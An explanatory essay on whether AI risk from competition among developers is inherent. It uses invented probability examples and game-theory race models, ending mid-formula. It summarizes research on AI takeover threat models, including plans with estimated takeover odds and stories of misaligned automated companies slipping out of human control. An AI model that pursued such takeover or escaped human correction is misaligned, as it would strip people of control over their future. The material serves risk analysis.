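# Is AI risk that comes from competition inherent? Judging by one ideal developer or by the whole field

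## What is an inherent AI risk, and why does it matter whose conduct is imagined to be ideal?

People often call a risk of artificial intelligence (AI) inherent when it would remain even if developers did everything right. This usage doesn't specify which developers, which matters for risks that come from competition between AI companies, because a danger that is absent when we imagine a single careful company can reappear when that company has rivals.

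Suppose a company has just trained a new AI model. Without a rival, it would test the model for six more months, but a rival has a similar model nearly ready, so the company releases its own now. The model has a dangerous fault that the extra testing would have caught. One could attribute the resulting risk to the technology, because training produced the fault without anyone intending it, and finding it takes half a year. One could also attribute the risk to the developer's conduct, because the company knew how to look for the fault and did not. The company would probably reply that its rival's model was coming out anyway, untested, and that waiting would have done little to protect the public.

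In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values and intentions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With gaps that small, a company that waited six months could lose its lead.

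How to reduce a risk depends on where it comes from. If it comes from the technology, the remedy is better engineering, such as a test that finds the fault in a week. If it comes from one company's habits, that company needs better management. If it comes from competition between companies, they all need to be bound by rules.

### The counterfactual test

Inherent risk is the risk that would remain if certain people followed the best feasible practice and everything else stayed the same. The rest of the current risk is operational, meaning that better practice by those same people would remove it.

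A fault that no amount of testing with known methods could detect is an inherent risk. The theft of a model because an employee left a password in a public file is an operational risk. The word "feasible" matters in the definition because if ideal practice included knowing everything, almost no risk would be inherent.

For these two examples, it hardly matters whose practice one improves. In the six-month case it matters a great deal, and the test does not specify who the "certain people" are. If only the one company improves its practice, its own model gets its six months, but the rival's model is released as before. If every company improves together, both models get their six months. So classifying a risk as "inherent" or "operational" is incomplete without stating whose practice is assumed to improve.

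Anyone who calls AI risk inherent also has to specify which risk they mean. A company's own risk is the chance that its systems cause a catastrophe, while world risk is the chance that anyone's systems do. When the company waits, its own risk falls, but world risk may fall by much less.

### Four idealizations

An idealization is the imagined case that the test relies on, in which some people's conduct becomes ideal and everyone else's stays as it is. Four idealizations matter for competition.

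| Idealization | Whose conduct is ideal | What the others do | The six-month case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ideal developer among rivals | One developer's | They behave as they do now | The company waits and its rival releases |
| Sole ideal developer | One developer's | There are no others | The company waits and nobody else has a model to release |
| Every developer ideal separately | Each developer's | Each follows best practice, with no agreement among them | Each company decides for itself, without a promise from the other |
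| Coordinated field | All developers' | All act on one joint plan, by agreement or under enforced rules | Both companies wait |

The phrase "a single ideal lab" could mean a developer with rivals or one without. A developer with rivals could lose ground if it spent six months testing, and another company's model could do harm in the meantime. Neither problem arises for a developer without rivals, so it is easy to picture that developer doing the testing. Someone who pictures the lab alone and concludes that good practice removes the risk has removed both the competition and the bad practice, but credited the whole improvement to good practice.

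Real companies have rivals. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's October 2026 claim that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. By his account, Anthropic waited while others went on working. Even if that account is fully accurate, it is evidence about what one developer can do among rivals, not about what a developer would do without them.

The difference between good conduct by each developer and a joint plan is less obvious, since ideal developers might seem to need no agreement. Executives argued over this point in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so on its own. As an example, he said Meta had postponed the release of its Muse agent to make it more secure, and had not waited for other labs to promise the same (Thomas, 2026,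 *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Amodei had asked for permission under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. By the end of November he was arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough and that the whole frontier industry needed legally enforceable standards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

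Zuckerberg's position amounts to a claim that it is enough for each company to behave well on its own, while Amodei holds that this falls short without a common rule. *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, says that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump stand in the way of a coordinated effort. Meta's delay shows that one company can postpone one product, but not whether every company would accept a delay long enough to make it lose its position.

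### How competition affects safety

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. In the six-month case, it is half a year of sales and whatever lead the company had. Executives describe such costs without giving figures. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) carry significant costs. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, from Scripps News, reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

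Competition-driven risk arises because developers reduce safety to keep up with rivals or overtake them, usually in a race. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define an unsafe development race as one in which two teams compete to build powerful AI in the hope of wealth or power, and the competition leads each to take risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. In their account, the teams may fully understand the danger and still move resources out of safety work. The company that gives up its six months of testing is in such a race.

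Selection against cautious developers can happen without any developer changing its standards, because those who spend more on safety lose influence to those who spend less. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, illustrates this with a fictional story about companies that use AI. Some firms insist on keeping human workers and never abandon that commitment, but they cannot match the prices of fully automated competitors. Eventually almost every company has either automated completely or closed.

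We can't tell from the story whether selection among AI developers works this way, because that is an empirical question. Zuckerberg has predicted the reverse: "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He may be right if customers can recognize a trustworthy system and will pay for it. If they mostly notice speed and price, the careful developer keeps its own risk low but supplies a shrinking share of the world's AI systems.

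The excuse that a rival would have released anyway depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a developer's systems, and marginal risk is what they add to the risk that rivals' systems already pose. If one model on the market already gives hackers dangerous help, a second model with the same ability may add little marginal risk, though its absolute risk is as high as the first one's. The company in the six-month case is making a claim about marginal risk when it says that waiting would have benefited the public very little.

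### Direct risks and social conditions in ARCHES

Critch and Krueger's report on human extinction offers one way to separate danger in the technology from danger in its social setting. Its central concept is prepotent AI, meaning technology that would transform the world in a way humans could not stop. If such technology were also misaligned, humanity would not survive its deployment.

Tier 1 of their scheme contains the ways in which misaligned prepotent AI could come into use. There are five:

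- no single team is primarily responsible for developing it
- its developers fail to recognize that it is prepotent
- its developers fail to recognize that it is misaligned
- it escapes, or someone steals or releases it, against its developers' wishes
- its developers deploy it voluntarily, out of indifference, malice or confusion

Tier 2 contains social conditions that make Tier 1 events more likely. Critch and Krueger list four but do not regard the list as complete: unsafe development races, the economic displacement of people by machines, the weakening of human abilities through reliance on AI, and the breakdown of serious discussion about the danger. These conditions are two causal steps from extinction, one more than Tier 1 events.

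In this scheme, a race therefore leads to catastrophe only through the Tier 1 events. Hurried teams are more likely to miss what their system can do or is disposed to do, and they find it harder to put security in place. A military or terrorist organization in the race might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to defeat the others. The untested fault in the six-month case would appear in both tiers, as a misalignment that the developers failed to recognize and as the product of a race. Both descriptions are correct, and the scheme has no method for dividing the risk between them.

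The tiers also don't match the line between inherent and operational risk. An accidental release belongs to Tier 1, yet better management could prevent many such accidents. Uncoordinated development is even harder to place. Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and that a second group publishes an algorithm from which the system acquires it. Each group might pass an inspection of its own work, because the danger comes from the combination, which nobody was responsible for checking. So Tier 1, the tier nearest to the technology, already contains a risk that might remain even if each developer separately acted with care.

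### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) criticized the habit of sorting AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. They added structure, meaning the environment and incentives that shape what people do. AI can change this structure, for instance by making a country's nuclear forces easier to find, which gives its leaders a reason to strike early in a crisis. The structure can also affect how people build AI.

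Someone who thinks about accidents imagines a more careful engineer, and someone who thinks about misuse imagines a malicious person without the motive or the means. In both imagined cases, changing one agent greatly reduces the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

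Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched it off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

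The example supports a narrower conclusion than the avalanche comparison suggests. If Uber had left the braking system on, the car could have stopped, so one ideal developer among rivals would have been enough to prevent that death. Part of the pressure also came from inside the company. The structural claim is stronger for the industry as a whole, because other firms under the same pressure could make the same tradeoff even after Uber reformed.

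In terms of idealizations, a structural risk is roughly one that remains when a single developer becomes ideal but its rivals do not. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shifting behaviour "in a coordinated way", through shared norms and institutions. They do not consider the case where every developer improves separately.

Dafoe later co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which defines structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. Because this definition considers changes to one person or system rather than to a whole company, a failure that no single employee could have stopped might count as structural even if better management would have removed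 it. "Structural" and "inherent" therefore do not mean the same thing. The paper leaves structural risks out of its technical programme because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly create alone.

Others doubt that competition should be its own category of risk. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat it as a "risk amplifier" that makes misuse, misalignment and wider social harms more likely. They note that drug companies compete intensely but seldom race to the bottom on safety, which they attribute to regulation, liability and the preferences of patients and doctors. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, presents structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural,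 but one can still ask how much a given risk would fall if incentives changed.

The labels also imply different things about blame. In a comment on another forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. That fits the Uber case badly, because the engineers chose to switch off the brake, even though they were under pressure from the market and their own management.

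## How much does the risk change between one careful developer and a careful field?

An invented example can show how much one developer's care lowers the risk to everyone. Suppose five developers are building the same kind of powerful AI system. Each has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe with ordinary practice and a 0.5% chance with ideal practice. Nobody has measured such chances, and these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

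Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that a disaster at one developer makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely. The world then escapes catastrophe only if all five developers avoid causing one. Multiplying their five chances of avoiding it gives the chance that the world escapes, and world risk is what is left:

world risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

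Here p₁ is the first developer's own risk, p₂ the second's, and so on. If all five developers follow ordinary practice, world risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%. If one of them becomes ideal, one factor rises from 0.96 to 0.995, and world risk falls to 15.5%.

The reformed developer has cut its own risk to an eighth of what it was, so it could truthfully announce that its systems are eight times safer. But world risk has fallen by only about a sixth.

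| Who is developing AI | Own risk of the developer in question | World risk |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, none ideal | 4% | 18.5% |
| Five developers, one ideal | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Five developers, all ideal | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| A sole developer with ordinary practice | 4% | 4% |
| A sole ideal developer | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Removing the four rivals without changing how the remaining developer works lowers world risk from 18.5% to 4%. Ideal practice accounts for only the last 3.5 points of the drop, from 4% to 0.5%.

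With one ideal developer among rivals, the risk falls only from 18.5 points to 15.5, so nearly all of it looks inherent. If every developer separately becomes ideal, the risk falls to 2.5 points with the same technology, and nearly all of the original risk looks operational.

World risk falls to 12.4% when a second developer becomes ideal, 9.2% with a third, 5.9% with a fourth and 2.5% with a fifth. Each of these reforms lowers the risk by about three percentage points, no matter which developer makes it, so none is decisive on its own.

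The number of developers affects the risk even when all of them are careful. Nine ideal developers together would pose a risk of 4.4%, slightly more than a single developer with ordinary practice.

### When failures are linked or rivals react

The assumption of independence is doubtful because developers may train their models with similar methods, and a flaw in one of those methods could affect all of the models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes a related problem among AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. When agents are too similar, one unusual input can make all of them fail at once, and an observer may mistake their shared error for independent confirmation. Developers who checked each other's models with similar tests could make the same mistake.

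In the extreme case, one random number from 1 to 1,000 determines the outcome for all five developers. An ordinary developer causes a catastrophe if the number is 40 or lower, and an ideal developer does so only if it is 5 or lower. With five ordinary developers, world risk is 4%. If one of them becomes ideal, world risk is still 4%, because the other four still cause a catastrophe at any number up to 40. If all five become ideal, world risk drops to 0.5%, the same as for a sole ideal developer.

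Linked failures thus make the total risk smaller and one developer's care less useful. They also strengthen the excuse that a rival would have released a dangerous model anyway. If failures are fully linked, an ordinary developer that joins four others adds no marginal risk, even though its absolute risk is 4%. All five could make this excuse and be right about their own contributions, but the world would still face a 4% risk. If failures are independent, the excuse is much weaker, because the fifth ordinary developer adds 3.4 percentage points to world risk, while an ideal one would add 0.4.

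Now suppose the reforming developer also influences its four rivals, perhaps by publishing its safety methods or by leading customers to expect the same care from everyone. If each rival's risk falls from 4% to 2%, world risk falls to 8.2%. About three points of the total 10.2-point reduction come from the developer's own systems, and the rest come from its influence on the rivals.

That influence could be the main contribution of a careful company that is behind. *Ten people on the inside*, a forum post about companies with very little will to reduce risk, suggests that responsible companies might put safety research first if the leader were irresponsible. It also suggests that outsiders in general should plan work that the few safety-minded people inside the leading company could use.

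The ideal developer's influence can also raise a rival's risk. Suppose the ideal developer was ahead, and its slowdown hands the lead to a careless rival whose own risk rises from 4% to 10%. The other three stay at 4%. World risk is then 20.8%, higher than if nobody had reformed. In this example, the slowdown does more harm than good whenever it pushes the rival's risk above about 7.4%. The ideal developer's own risk is 0.5% in both the helpful example and this harmful one, so anyone who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

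### Two meanings of ideal conduct

It seems odd to call a developer ideal if its conduct makes the world less safe. This is because "ideal" has two meanings here.

An ideal developer may be one that never cuts safety, whatever its rivals do. It takes its six months of testing and accepts that a careless company may get ahead. An ideal developer may also be one that does whatever is best for the world given what its rivals do. If that developer expected slowing down to raise world risk from 18.5% to 20.8%, it wouldn't slow down.

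If none of the five developers ever cuts safety, competition-driven risk is zero by definition. In the example with independent failures, the remaining 2.5% risk comes from faults that even the best feasible practice would miss.

If all five developers do what is best given what the others do, the outcome depends on what they expect of one another. Suppose each wants only to lower world risk but believes that some rival would be reckless with the lead. Each then keeps up its pace and its ordinary practice, and world risk stays at 18.5%. If each instead trusts the others to be careful, its best choice is to be careful too, because a developer that went back to ordinary practice alone would raise world risk from 2.5% to 5.9%. An agreement with reliable inspections might supply that trust. Real companies also want the profits of winning, which give them further reasons to cut safety.

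Safety researchers who write plans for a responsible company tend to have the second kind of developer in mind. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is written for an imaginary developer called Magma, whose only goal is to minimize risks on the largest scale. A developer with that goal has to consider what its rivals will do if it stops.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a more recent plan for what this could involve. It summarizes rough working notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, two AI risk researchers. They imagine a responsible company that leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months. The company keeps improving its models until they could take over AI research, including safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making the models trustworthy before letting them manage further development.

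The company could stop earlier, when it was surer of controlling its models. Greenblatt and Larsen think it should usually continue, because stronger models speed up safety research and the company has only a few months to use them. They accept some extra risk of losing control at that stage because they expect continuing to lower the risk to the world as a whole. The company's own risk might therefore be higher than it would be without rivals, even if it made no mistakes. The notes call takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome" of the plan.

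The roadmap also discusses the opposite policy, under the name "self immolation". The leading company would stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it, and put all its resources into safety work that it could pass on to whoever took the lead. Stopping would also show governments that the company took the danger seriously. But competitors might fail to use the work properly, and chief executives would probably refuse to give up the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen still think it plausible that people will look back on self immolation as the obviously right choice.

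They also caution that a company that wants to stay ahead has an interest in believing that competitors would misuse the safety work. The same caution applies to the second meaning of ideal conduct in general. An outsider can check whether a company completed six months of testing much more easily than whether it was right that its rivals would have done worse. A company pessimistic enough about its rivals can justify almost any cut to safety. The rule never to cut safety is easier to verify, but it can leave the most careful company with the least influence.

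### Greenblatt's estimates

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier compared five situations, including that of the responsible leader. The situations differ in how much political will there is to prevent an AI takeover and how much time this allows for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes room for safety work | What is available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled advance in AI |
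| B | The United States government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost no dedicated effort |

He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Plan A resembles a coordinated field, and Plan C resembles one ideal developer among rivals, except that this developer is in the lead.

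These percentages are one researcher's judgments about different worlds, and nobody has measured the effects behind them. Subtracting 7 from 75 doesn't give the effect of an agreement, because the worlds differ in much more than coordination. A world whose governments cooperate for ten years has far more time for research than one in which almost nobody tries, and its leaders have probably seen stronger evidence of danger.

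The scale has no plan for two of the idealizations, a sole developer without rivals and a field in which every company is careful without an agreement. The estimates therefore can't settle Zuckerberg's dispute with Amodei over whether it is enough for each company to act well on its own. They do suggest that Greenblatt expects substantial risk to remain even with strong cooperation, because a 7% chance of AI takeover is still large, though much lower than 75%.

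Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, in which company leaders and staff matter most. This is a judgment about where effort will be useful, and it is compatible with thinking that Plan A would be much safer if it could be achieved.

Later, in July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* covered the coordinated case much more fully, with a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Greenblatt among its six authors. They recommend the scenario but don't predict that it will happen.

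According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. In the five-developer example, spreading power across ten ideal developers instead of five would raise world risk from 2.5% to 4.9%. But the example leaves out the danger that a few people with powerful AI could dominate everyone else, which is a reason to accept the added risk. A joint plan could also limit how many projects attempt the most dangerous work, which isn't guaranteed when developers each act well on their own.

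The safety of a coordinated field depends on its agreement holding. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* identifies the breakdown of the deal and secret projects as two major risks that would remain under a slowdown, and ranks breakdown as the larger. One proposed safeguard would make it easier to destroy both sides' computing power if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* casts doubt on whether this arrangement would last, because it works only while both countries remain convinced that racing ahead carries an unacceptable risk of takeover. That conviction could weaken under a new president or as public support fades.

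Suppose that, in the invented example, there is a one-in-five chance that the agreement fails and all five developers return to ordinary practice. That chance raises world risk from 2.5% to about 5.7%. A strict idealization would exclude the failure, since developers who have broken their agreement are no longer a coordinated field. But the higher figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on such an agreement.

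### When no single system is at fault

All these calculations assume that a catastrophe starts with one developer's system. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one.

The main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. As in the *TASRA* story, firms that hold back from automation fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a self-sufficient network. People enjoy plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to argue in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realize that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies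 eventually use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand better reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues if a participant drops out and that it matters little who takes which step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one member away.

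The same may be true of AI companies. Making one company's systems safe, or closing the company, would not stop the process, and Critch thinks either step might be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them compete. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, commented as tkgilbert that the structure of a market explains such failures better than the choices of individual firms. He would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to gain control of their regulators.

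In a shorter story about war, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, and each promises to answer an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another people carry out the orders they were given. Better detection would make this war less likely, as Critch acknowledges, but so would a less dangerous way of deterring attacks. A country that perfected its own system would still be at risk from a false alarm in the other country's.

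Readers have challenged some of the stories' assumptions. One reviewer, who still recommends the post to every student, objected that it treats companies as too efficient. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. Another reviewer thought the biggest dangers do come from AI systems with goals of their own, and that the post distracts from them.

The story also depends on whom the companies serve. A fully automated company could have an AI system that faithfully serves its shareholders and still trade as quickly and produce as cheaply as its competitors. Those shareholders need water and air, so they would have reason to stop the company before supplies ran out. The story can end in extinction only if the systems stop serving the owners, or if the owners cannot act together because each sees that one company's restraint would save very little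 water. In Critch's telling, the companies' true aims lie in opaque software that even their boards do not understand. The main story is therefore partly about misaligned systems, and better practice by their developers might prevent some of the harm.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a risk that can arise even if the AI systems are faithful. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can protest, strike or refuse orders.

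If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the dependence disappears. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. People as a whole may lose influence over how they live even if each decision to use AI is sensible and each system does what its operator asked. They may remain prosperous but decide little or, in a worse outcome, no longer be able to afford land, energy or food.

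Kulveit and colleagues expect the usual remedies to interfere with one another. The state can give an income to people who lose their wages, but they then depend on a state that no longer needs them. The more it costs to follow rules that limit the use of AI, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If only some countries adopt such rules, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence. They therefore regard limits on AI mostly as a temporary measure that requires international coordination.

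Competition among customers would still create risk even if every developer were ideal. A sole ideal developer, with no rivals, could sell a safe system to thousands of companies and dozens of governments that compete with one another. Suppose, again only for illustration, that this competition has an independent 3% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment. With five ideal developers, world risk would be 5.4% instead of 2.5%. With one, it would be 3.5% instead of 0.5%, and most of it would come from competition among customers. To remove this risk, we would also have to assume ideal conduct by states and by companies that use AI, or let developers decide what their customers may do with it.

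*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies AI risks by their causes, similarly treats gradual loss of control as the result of many agents' actions, with no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection has to come after development, from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on a chain of plausible incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that it relies too heavily on the momentum of technology. He says such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to form movements, fight over AI and change its course, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive,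 because expecting them is enough to provoke conflict.

His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and resist. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments with AI police and soldiers would have less to fear from protest. But this explains how resistance could fail without establishing that it would. If Jedlička is right that resistance will come early, while governments still need workers and soldiers, early resistance could lower world risk without any developer improving its practice. But he also thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

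## Why would developers who all fear disaster still cut safety in a race?

The example of five developers used a fixed level of care for each company and added up the danger. Researchers can use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much care each company would take given its rivals' choices. They have built several models in which every developer fears a disaster but still cuts safety.

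They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone and still last, because no developer gains by being the only one to leave it.

### A race to build the first AI

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

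The winner's safety level, s, then determines everyone's risk of disaster. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams usually differ a lot in skill, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

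In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. One team then considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings a gain of se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

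The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ / (en)

or total safety if µ is at least en. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

When two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those wins, so its expected value is 0.25. If one team raises its safety to 0.6, its chance of winning drops to 40.5% and its expected value to 0.243. If it instead lowers its safety to 0.4, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, but its expected value still drops, to 0.238.

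Both teams would be better off if both chose total safety. Each would win half the time, with no disasters, for an expected value of 0.5. But if one team lowered its safety level to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1, its own expected value would rise to 0.536. The rival would have the same incentive, and both would keep cutting safety until they reached a level of 0.5.

### More teams, more enmity and more information

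Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for better-informed teams, which each know their own capability but nobody else's. Strong teams then have room for precautions that weak teams lack. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, or total safety if x is at least k.

When every team knows every team's capability, only the gap between the best two teams, Δ (delta), matters. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its safety to Δ below the leader's. It will do this if it would rather win with an AI that unsafe than let the leader win. The leader can remove this incentive by setting its own safety level, s, to Δ/e, or by choosing total safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 1 and Δ = 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

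Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these formulas:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k, otherwise kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e, otherwise (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n + 1)) + 1 |

Some worked values show how the parts interact:

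| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Lower enmity and a greater weight on skill never raise the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but the last two rows contain an exception. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut safety, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

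Risk is lowest in every case when teams don't know how strong they or their rivals are. A team without this knowledge can't tell that a rival is close or that it has a weakness to make up for, so it has less reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues call this harm from knowledge an information hazard. Which kind of knowledge does more harm depends on the other numbers, as the third and fourth rows show.

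### One team, or one careful team out of two

Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse the case of a single team, but in their set-up such a team would win however much precautions slowed it down. It would therefore choose total safety, and the chance of disaster would be zero.

That zero depends on assuming that total safety removes all danger and that a team without rivals has no other reason to hurry. These assumptions make competition the only source of risk in the model, so the model can't be evidence that most real AI risk comes from competition.

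Suppose instead that even total safety left a 5% chance of disaster. The two teams in the first example would still choose a safety level of 0.5, because the remaining danger lowers the value of every success in the same proportion. They would face a 52.5% chance of disaster, while a sole team would face 5%. If we judge by a sole ideal developer, 5 percentage points of the two teams' risk would be inherent and the other 47.5 would come from competition.

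The same set-up also shows how much one ideal developer among rivals could lower the risk. If one team chooses total safety and its rival stays at 0.5, the rival wins 87.5% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 43.8%. But the rival no longer needs to cut safety so deeply to win. If it knows about the other team's commitment and acts in its own interest, it raises its safety to about 0.82 and still wins two races in three. The chance of disaster is then 12.2%.

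One team's care removes either an eighth or three quarters of the risk, depending on how the rival responds. In the second case, the careful team's expected value also rises from 0.25 to 0.33. But the rival has to believe that the careful team won't quietly cut its own safety once the rival has relaxed, even though the careful team could gain more by doing so.

### The most reckless player sets the level

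*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) begins with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942, physicists in both the American and the German programmes worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Both sides wanted the weapon even though neither would have survived such an accident.

In his model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make it more powerful. Past some unknown level of looseness, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a player with strength x wins with a probability proportional to x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. With two players, the odds that a player who is 10% stronger wins are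 about 4 to 3 when α is 3, and about 17 to 1 when α is 30.

Polborn looks at pure-strategy equilibria, in which players make definite choices instead of leaving them to chance. In any such equilibrium, all players are equally strict about safety, even if some fear catastrophe much more than others. Any player stricter than the loosest one could relax a little and improve its chance of winning without changing the chance of catastrophe. So the stricter players relax until they match the loosest one.

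The most reckless player, the one that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, sets that common level because it is the most tempted to exceed it. A level is stable if this player does not want to exceed it, whatever the others prefer. Maximum recklessness by all players is also always an equilibrium, so Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium.

He gives an example in which the danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. With N players, of whom the most reckless values the prize at π (and catastrophe at −1), the safest equilibrium satisfies

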